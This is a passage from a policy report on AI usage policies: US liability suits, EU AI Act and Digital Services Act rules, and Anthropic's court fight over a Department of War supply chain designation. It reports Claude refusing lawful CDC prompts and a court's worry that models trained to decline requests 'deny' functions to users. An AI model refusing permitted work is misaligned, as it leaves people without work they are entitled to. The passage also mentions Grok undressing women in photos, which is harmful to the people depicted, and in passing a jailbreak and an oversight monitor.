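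Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability and leave the families to prove negligence. The Raines say it is a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courts face the same question about social media. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that social media companies mass-produce something and distribute it to billions of people, rather than providing an individual, human service to particular customers. The same is largely true of ChatGPT, although OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT generates every answer for one user. In a Florida case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a federal judge let claims of defective design go ahead in 2025 but left open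 whether the chatbot was a product. The parties then settled, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes.

OpenAI also faces plaintiffs who never used ChatGPT. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on October 14. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that a state government broke its terms of service.

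### The risk of publishing detailed rules

The Raines' lawyers could build an argument on two changes to the Model Spec because OpenAI publishes and dates each version. They would have had less to quote from a vaguer specification. A plaintiff suing Anthropic would find fewer fixed rules in its constitution to compare from one year to the next, but could ask why the company left such a dangerous subject to Claude's judgement.

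Keeping the rules secret would give a provider limited protection, since plaintiffs can obtain internal documents in discovery, and a jury may think worse of a rule that the company hid. Secrecy would also hurt users, who could no longer tell whether a refusal was a mistake or a policy. A provider is better protected if it records why it changed a safety rule and tests the new version in long conversations before release. If it bans a use that its systems can detect, it also needs to decide how those systems will respond as flags accumulate.

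Some providers may conclude that the 2022 rule was the safest for them, because "I can't answer that" is easy to defend in court. But people who tell a chatbot that they feel hopeless would get the same refusal, and most of them have broken no rule.

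## How European law treats usage policies

In the American cases so far, usage policies have mattered as contracts or as evidence. European Union legislation also gives them legal effects beyond those two roles. Under the AI Act, a provider's documents help determine who is responsible for a system. The Digital Services Act regulates how some companies write and enforce their rules, and consumer law can void unfair clauses.

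Some of these rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The AI Act dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibited practices | Applies since February 2025, with additions since December 2, 2026 |
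| AI Act: documentation of usage policies for general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | Starts on December 2, 2027 |
| Digital Services Act: clear terms and proportionate enforcement | Applies to ChatGPT's search function; further duties start in January 2027 |
| Unfair Contract Terms Directive | Dates from 1993 and applies to consumer contracts generally |

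### What providers must document

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the "acceptable use policies applicable". Under Annex XII, the provider must also give these policies to companies that build products on the model, such as a start-up that makes a tutoring app.

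Neither annex requires the provider to publish its usage policy or specifies what the policy should forbid. A provider with no usage policy arguably has nothing to document under this heading.

Free and open-source models are exempt from both lists unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it, so a developer that adds a long list of forbidden uses to an open-weight licence may lose the exemption.

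### Intended purpose

Usage policies matter more for finished products, which the Act calls AI systems. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those intended for recruitment. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation. A company can therefore influence its product's legal category by how it describes the product.

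This gives a company a reason to write "not for recruitment" in its terms and keep selling to recruiters. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted the excluded use. The limits would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's materials.

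The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise their products for human resources. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, the compliance company Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

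Under the draft, a provider might be better off banning a use outright than allowing it with safeguards. Anthropic's review and disclosure conditions for ranking job applicants are sensible, but they are also evidence that the company intends Claude for recruitment, at least when it supplies the finished chatbot and not just the model. A competitor that prohibited ranking and never advertised to recruiters would have a better chance of avoiding the high-risk category. If the Commission adopts this part unchanged, lawyers will have a reason to advise providers to ban uses they would otherwise allow with safeguards.

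### A firm that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm in Lyon pastes 300 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best 20 candidates, although the chatbot's terms forbid this. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of the system's provider. Whether the firm takes on those duties depends on what the chatbot company has told its customers.

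| | The company excludes recruitment in all its materials | The terms exclude recruitment, but the company advertises it |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the chatbot before the firm uses it | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Who has the provider's duties | The firm | The chatbot company |
| What the firm owes under the Act | The duties of both a provider and a user | The duties of a user |
| What the chatbot company owes for this use | Probably nothing | Risk management, documentation, testing and registration |
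| Position under the contract | The firm is in breach | The firm is in breach, but can point to the advertising |

Under the Act, a business that uses a high-risk system is a deployer. It must have competent people oversee the system and must tell applicants that it is in use. The firm could manage this, but a provider must also document how the system works and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. That is much harder for a firm that knows almost nothing about the model's training data.

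Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help by supplying information and technical access. Under the Act's 2024 text, however, the provider does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The firm would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them, and its only realistic way to comply would be to stop the ranking. Without such a law, the chatbot company could do little more than close the firm's account, but under the Act its clause could expose the firm to a public fine.

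The exception is badly drafted because it cancels the whole paragraph that contains the duty to help, and that paragraph also releases the original provider from responsibility for the system. Read literally, the exception would keep a company responsible for recruitment uses only if the company had clearly excluded them. A court would probably avoid that result, because the exception ends by referring only to the documentation.

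It is also unclear how much use amounts to changing a system's purpose. A recruiter who tries the chatbot once on ten CVs has used it for recruitment, but it would be odd to treat the recruiter's firm as the maker of a recruitment system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

These high-risk duties don't apply to the firm until December 2027, but it must still follow its contract and the laws on discrimination and data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice applied this restriction to a company that calculated credit scores, because lenders relied heavily on its scores. The restriction might also apply to an employer that interviews only the chatbot's top 20 candidates.

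### Which AI services the Digital Services Act covers

Article 14 of the Digital Services Act is the EU rule that comes closest to regulating how a provider enforces its usage policy. The Act regulates intermediaries, such as social networks and search engines, which carry other people's information or help people find it. Article 14 requires them to explain in their terms, in plain language, what restrictions they place on information users provide and how they moderate it, including by algorithm. They must enforce these restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression.

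Article 14 covers chatbots only in part. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the Commission and OpenAI had both treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024. Those duties include Article 14. From January 2027, OpenAI must also assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Article 14 also requires very large services to publish a short summary of their terms.

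It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary conversations, in which ChatGPT does not search the web. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), a request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the Commission does not seem to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision. They think the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. But this duty would not necessarily give chat users the protection of Article 14.

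The Act can also cover AI features inside other services. The Commission took this view in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results, are one such feature. The Commission does not appear to have designated Claude or Mistral's Le Chat. Both can search the web, so the general duties might apply to that function, but this seems unsettled.

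Even where Article 14 applies, its wording does not fit chatbots well. It concerns restrictions on information that users provide, and a filter that blocks a prompt could count as one. But when a model declines to write something, the restriction is on the model's text, which the user did not provide.

The choice of category also affects appeals. If a social network removes a user's post or suspends an account, the Act gives the user the right to complain internally and to take the dispute to an outside body. These rights belong to users of online platforms, not search engines, so a banned Reddit user can seek outside review, but ChatGPT's designation does not give a banned ChatGPT user the same right. Stan explains that the platform category would have been awkward because it could have implied that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content, for which platforms are generally not liable.

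### The test for unfair terms

Consumer law applies to a chatbot whether or not it searches the web. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers terms that a business sets without negotiating them with the consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually remains in force. National courts must consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer has not raised the issue. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including some of the compulsory arbitration clauses that American courts usually enforce.

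Courts do not apply the unfairness test to a contract's main subject matter if the wording is plain. This makes a ban on erotica hard to challenge, because the ban arguably just describes the service. Anthropic's right to suspend users it merely suspects of a violation is easier to challenge, since a paying customer could lose the service without breaking any rule. A court would probably also consider whether the customer could appeal or get a refund.

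The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so the firm in Lyon cannot rely on it. A novelist who uses a chatbot for paid work probably cannot either.

### Six services from a consumer's position

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat from the position of an EU consumer. They used the versions online on November 6, 2025, and included linked documents only if the terms made them part of the contract. This left 21 documents. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service, such as whether the provider guaranteed any level of accuracy.

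The two readers' answers differed 86 times, on about a quarter of the questions, usually because only one of them had found relevant information. An annotator with experience of legal terms settled the differences. A consumer reading alone, without a list of questions, would probably miss more. The terms could also be hard to find. Copilot's links led to a marketing page, and the researchers found the terms specific to Copilot through a web search, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* page on the study's method.

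None of the six providers described the features that customers would get or promised any level of accuracy, performance or stability, even to those who paid. They gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but could change the service itself without notice, for example by replacing a subscriber's model with a weaker one. Under the directive's annex, a term that lets a provider change a service without a valid reason may be unfair, so much would depend on the provider's reason.

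All the providers except Google stated in their terms that they trained models on users' conversations unless the user opted out. Pandit and colleagues left Google's privacy policy out of their study because Google's terms did not link to it, but earlier research had found a similar statement there. Anthropic could still use a conversation after the user opted out if the user had rated an answer in it. Only Microsoft's terms allowed it to use conversations for advertising. All the providers except DeepSeek forbade users to train models on the outputs. Pandit and colleagues consider this ban unfair to hobbyists, who pose no commercial threat.

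All six made users solely responsible for what they typed and what the model answered, and none accepted liability for the answers. Users write the questions, but the company chooses the training data, hidden instructions and filters that shape the answers. A user could therefore lose an account over an answer she neither wanted nor could have predicted. None of the terms specified which violations would lead to a suspension and which to a permanent ban.

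Mistral and DeepSeek had more unusual terms. Mistral's terms prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it, and did not distinguish consumers from businesses. DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived.

The finding against DeepSeek is the best supported. In a 2016 case about Amazon's terms, the Court of Justice held that a choice-of-law clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only that law applies. EU consumers keep the mandatory protection of their own country's law when a business directs its services there.

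The argument about quality and liability is less certain. Most of the disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows, and EU law already entitles consumers to digital services that meet reasonable expectations. A consumer who sues may therefore lose few rights because of a disclaimer, but others may read it and decide they have no case. Pandit and colleagues call these clauses "potentially unfair", and no court seems to have ruled on them. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have since changed some of their documents, but the researchers' preliminary check found that several of the main problems remained.

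### Do these laws decide what a policy permits?

The AI Act's documentation rules require companies to write usage policies but largely leave open what those policies should permit. Both the shortest and the longest list in Klyman's survey would satisfy Annex XI. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act likewise leaves each company to choose its restrictions, and even a very restrictive rule can meet its plain-language requirement.

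Supporters can reply that other rules limit what a provider can authorise. Article 5 of the AI Act, for example, prohibits using AI to infer employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason. Since December 2 it has also prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Fundamental rights also make some restrictions harder to defend. If Article 14 covered a chatbot's refusals, a provider whose model would argue only one side of the debate over transgender women in sport would struggle to show that it applied its rules objectively. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business, which a provider could cite if it declined to discuss the subject at all. EU law is therefore much clearer about what a provider must prohibit than about what it must permit.

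Article 5 also appears to have influenced the text of usage policies. OpenAI's bans on predicting crime from profiling and on classifying people by their behaviour or traits resemble two of the article's prohibitions. But the AI Act prohibits this classification only if it leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment, such as treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. OpenAI's ban does not have this condition. A psychologist in Paris who has a model rate her volunteers for extraversion may therefore comply with the AI Act and still break OpenAI's policy. The policy also binds a colleague in Chicago, to whom the Act does not apply.

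## Anthropic and the US Department of War

EU law leaves AI providers largely free to forbid lawful uses. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, refused to keep buying AI with such restrictions. It demanded an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic would not give up two restrictions, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the government could do so.

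### The terms Anthropic had given the department

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of War started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. One of its agencies had already vetted the company for 18 months and given it a Top Secret clearance.

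The department worked under a version of the usage policy that Anthropic had tailored to it by contract, rather than the public one. By January 2026 this version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes lethal autonomous warfare as warfare in which a system picks out a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike by itself.

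Anthropic had almost no way to enforce either restriction. In the commercial version of Claude, safeguards can intervene while the model is running. In Claude Gov, a monitor only recorded risk scores, which did not affect the model's answers. Anthropic could not see these scores or the department's prompts, so if an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from news reports.

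### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for models free of usage-policy constraints on lawful military uses. It ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

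Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He did not think Claude was yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake would cause. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user had intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

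Two episodes made the department more suspicious. In one, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an attack would take this to mean that he needed a company's permission.

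An Anthropic executive then questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a small news site, cites press reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed to the department before the government acted that the company did not object to the use.

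On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

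### The President's order and the two designations

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred every military supplier, even a caterer at a naval base, from subscribing to Claude.

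Hegseth's two formal designations, dated March 3 and each made under a different statute, were narrower. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress first enacted in 2010, lets the department exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

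The Justice Department later told the California court that military contractors could keep using Claude in their work for other customers. Under the Section 3252 designation, they could also use it as a tool to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under the 2018 law. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation on March 26, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's D.C. brief (2026). On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department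 of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither case concerns the export controls that the government imposed on two new Claude models in June, which Techdirt traces to a jailbreak.

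### The California ruling

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. But she found that the President's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

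She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

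The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. In his four-page memorandum, the only rationale in the official record, Michael complained that the company had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

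The email is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also considered it inconsistent to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which treats a supplier as essential, and then call the company a danger. That point is weaker, because if the department worried that Anthropic would withhold something it needed, compelling the company and replacing it are both sensible responses. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of that worry a month later.

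### How a refusal became a supply chain risk

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The case depended mainly on the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which is wider than the one Lin applied. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, extract data from it, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works.

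Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority gave the verbs their dictionary definitions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes these definitions, and the last column below applies them to Claude.

| Words in the statute | The majority's reading | Applied to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| "any person" | Includes an American supplier with good motives | Anthropic |
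| "manipulate" the design or operation | "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" | Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks |
| "deny" the function or use | "to decline to grant or allow" | Claude does not do what an officer asks |

On this reading, Anthropic could meet the definition without a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

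Anthropic replied that it had no back door and no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The department could in theory keep the version it had already tested, which would never change. But old models soon lose their value because AI improves so quickly, and the judges wrote that the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The department will need the next version, and Anthropic will decide in training what that version refuses.

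Both courts therefore knew that Anthropic replaces its models instead of updating them, but drew opposite conclusions. Lin saw each replacement as a chance for the department to test the product before relying on it, while Katsas saw it as a chance for Anthropic to change what the product will do. Testing would easily catch a model that refused to discuss targets at all, but it might miss a refusal that occurs only in a rare wartime situation, whichever company made the model.

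The opinion is weakest where it connects the contract to the model's behavior. The two disputed restrictions were promises that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, so they could not have stopped a strike. The majority relied instead on the point that Anthropic also "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In one known case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

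Claiming a military risk requires predicting that a company willing to lose a $200 million agreement over two restrictions might also train those restrictions into a later model, which nobody had yet built. This prediction is plausible. Claude's constitution includes privacy and political freedom among its values, so Claude might refuse to help with mass surveillance even if nobody at Anthropic had decided that the department's version should.

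The majority's reasoning applies well beyond Anthropic. Every large provider trains its models to refuse some requests, and each refusal denies the user a function in the majority's sense. A rival that accepted "any lawful use" would still supply a model that might decline a lawful order, so the definition doesn't distinguish it from Anthropic. That distinction is left to the Secretary's judgement, because the law also requires him to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

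Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in May that the government could take a less intrusive measure by not buying Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would not have removed Claude from the systems of the Department of War's contractors. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow and expensive inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Yet the Justice Department had told the California court that the Department of War could direct its contractors not to use Claude for the department's work without relying on the Section 3252 designation, which suggests that it had a milder option.

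The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion, but the department claimed urgency and gave none. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because the department sent its reasons on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and rejected it on June 3.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports the opposite in its summary of the case, apparently because it left out the word "not".

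Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Lawyers often assume that a general term at the end of a list covers only things like those before it, so a sign that bans "knives, guns and other items" from a courtroom does not ban umbrellas. Because the statute's list includes sabotage and maliciously adding an unwanted function, Henderson concluded that "otherwise manipulate" must mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the law's legislative history, which she read as concerned with "nefarious actors".

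Anthropic had deceived nobody, since it had written its restrictions into a contract and the department had worked under them. Henderson did not think Congress meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also pointed out that if enforcing a restriction is manipulation, as under the majority's definition, then a contractor willing and able to enforce one poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of it. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same label.

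The statute's wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. In 2018 it also wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary", and "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert". The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But changing "adversary" to "any person" mainly widens the group of people who can be saboteurs, to include a disloyal American engineer, for example. It does not follow that openly declining to sell something is sabotage.

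The biggest problem is the definition of "deny", which covers ordinary licence limits. If a company sells the army 500 licences for a mapping program and the software locks out a 501st user, the company has set up the program to decline to allow its use. Nobody would ordinarily call that a security threat. The majority would presumably answer that no Secretary would find it necessary to exclude such a company, but the company would then be relying on the Secretary's good sense for protection the definition doesn't provide.

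Some commentators outside the court agree with Henderson. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns that the ruling treats open licensing terms like hostile acts and lets a protection against foreign espionage be used to coerce suppliers. CCIA's members sell to the government and have an interest in keeping their own terms, but that does not make this reading of the statute wrong.

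### Did the government punish speech?

The two statutes differ enough that both courts could be right about their definitions. The courts' rulings on free speech are much harder to reconcile because they concern the same events.

The D.C. majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the passage Reason reproduces, Katsas relies on the timeline. The department hired Anthropic in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when Amodei refused the contract term. Katsas concludes that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". Henderson did not reach this question, since she had already found the exclusion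 unlawful.

The timeline is good evidence that the department did not mind Anthropic's general views. It is weaker evidence for the last few weeks, when Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. A dispute over a contract term explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Hegseth would forbid a caterer from buying it. The D.C. Circuit did not have to justify that ban, which went well beyond the designation it was reviewing.

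| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was notice afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Did the department need to try milder measures? | The record showed no sign that it had considered any | It could make a clean break |
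| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

In practice, the government needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of the department's systems, so the D.C. ruling matters more to Anthropic's military business. The California ruling removed the ban on use by other agencies and the threat to contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which makes it more important to everyone else.

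On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

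The full court had not decided whether to take the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, and full courts turn down most requests to rehear a case. The court still seems not to have decided by early December.

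### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. This restriction would loosen if the department relaxed its policy, whereas Anthropic's would not have. After criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

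OpenAI also planned to keep its model in the cloud and run its own safety software there. According to the Northern District of California, Amodei dismissed this software as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. If the software works as OpenAI described it, it gives OpenAI more power to block a military request than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. Under the D.C. Circuit's definition, it would be a clearer case of "denying" a function. The department evidently cared more about whether a company claimed the right to stop the model than whether it had the technical means to do so.

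Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees in March that they might approve of one military strike and object to another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February, before the ultimatum to Anthropic. Google reportedly followed in April with a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. That agreement is said to include language against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but no right for Google to veto lawful operations.

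The clause may also spread to civilian agencies. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a standard AI clause that would let agencies use a supplier's system for any lawful government purpose. The draft also addressed refusals that result from a supplier's own discretionary policies, which goes further than a promise not to sue. A customer with a contractual right to a lawful use can still get a refusal, as the Centers for Disease Control did, because the contract doesn't change the model's training.

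### Who should decide?

The government's case is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a programme, and courts can stop an unlawful one, but the public has no comparable control over Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the administration, adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It argues that the military cannot be sure what it will be able to do if a supplier of something essential to a mission reserves control over lawful uses.

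Even a narrow restriction can have this effect. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so a supplier that writes the term into a contract will want a say in what it covers. If ten suppliers each had their own restrictions, officers would have to plan around all of them. The call about the Venezuelan operation worried the department even though Anthropic had no objection.

Anthropic's case begins with a manufacturer's knowledge of its product's limits. A company that refuses to certify its helicopter for a heavier load is not making military decisions, which Amodei accepted belong to the department and not to private companies. He described some uses as "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". An "any lawful use" clause does not address this problem, since relying on a machine that is not good enough can be lawful.

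This argument supports the restriction on weapons much better than the one on surveillance. Anthropic knows more than the department about how often Claude misidentifies an object, and it could lift the restriction when the model improves. It has no comparable expertise in how much the state should be allowed to know about its citizens. Its main objection on surveillance is that the law is out of date, which two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), also argued in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. A model that can combine such records for millions of people makes this gap in the law far more serious. It also makes "bound by law" a weaker assurance, especially since people watched in secret can seldom go to court.

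But a supplier does not need expertise to decline a sale. Anthropic may refuse to help with surveillance because it objects to it, and the department may refuse to buy a product with conditions attached. If both had done only that, the department would have had its clause from OpenAI and Anthropic would have lost a customer. Neither side's argument about who should make military decisions justifies going further than refusing a deal. The designation needs a separate justification, namely that Claude was dangerous to have in the supply chain at all. The government supported that claim with a four-page memorandum and a prediction about future training.

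Congress could settle the surveillance question without choosing between Anthropic and the Department of War. If it prohibited the mass analysis of purchased data about Americans, an "any lawful use" clause would exclude that use, whichever company supplied the model.

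## Grok's sexualised images and the laws of different countries

The US government penalised Anthropic for refusing uses that the law allowed, whereas xAI got into trouble with governments because its chatbot Grok made images that many countries' laws forbid. Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owned. In late December 2025, X users found that this account would undress a woman in a photo if asked, and post the altered picture publicly.

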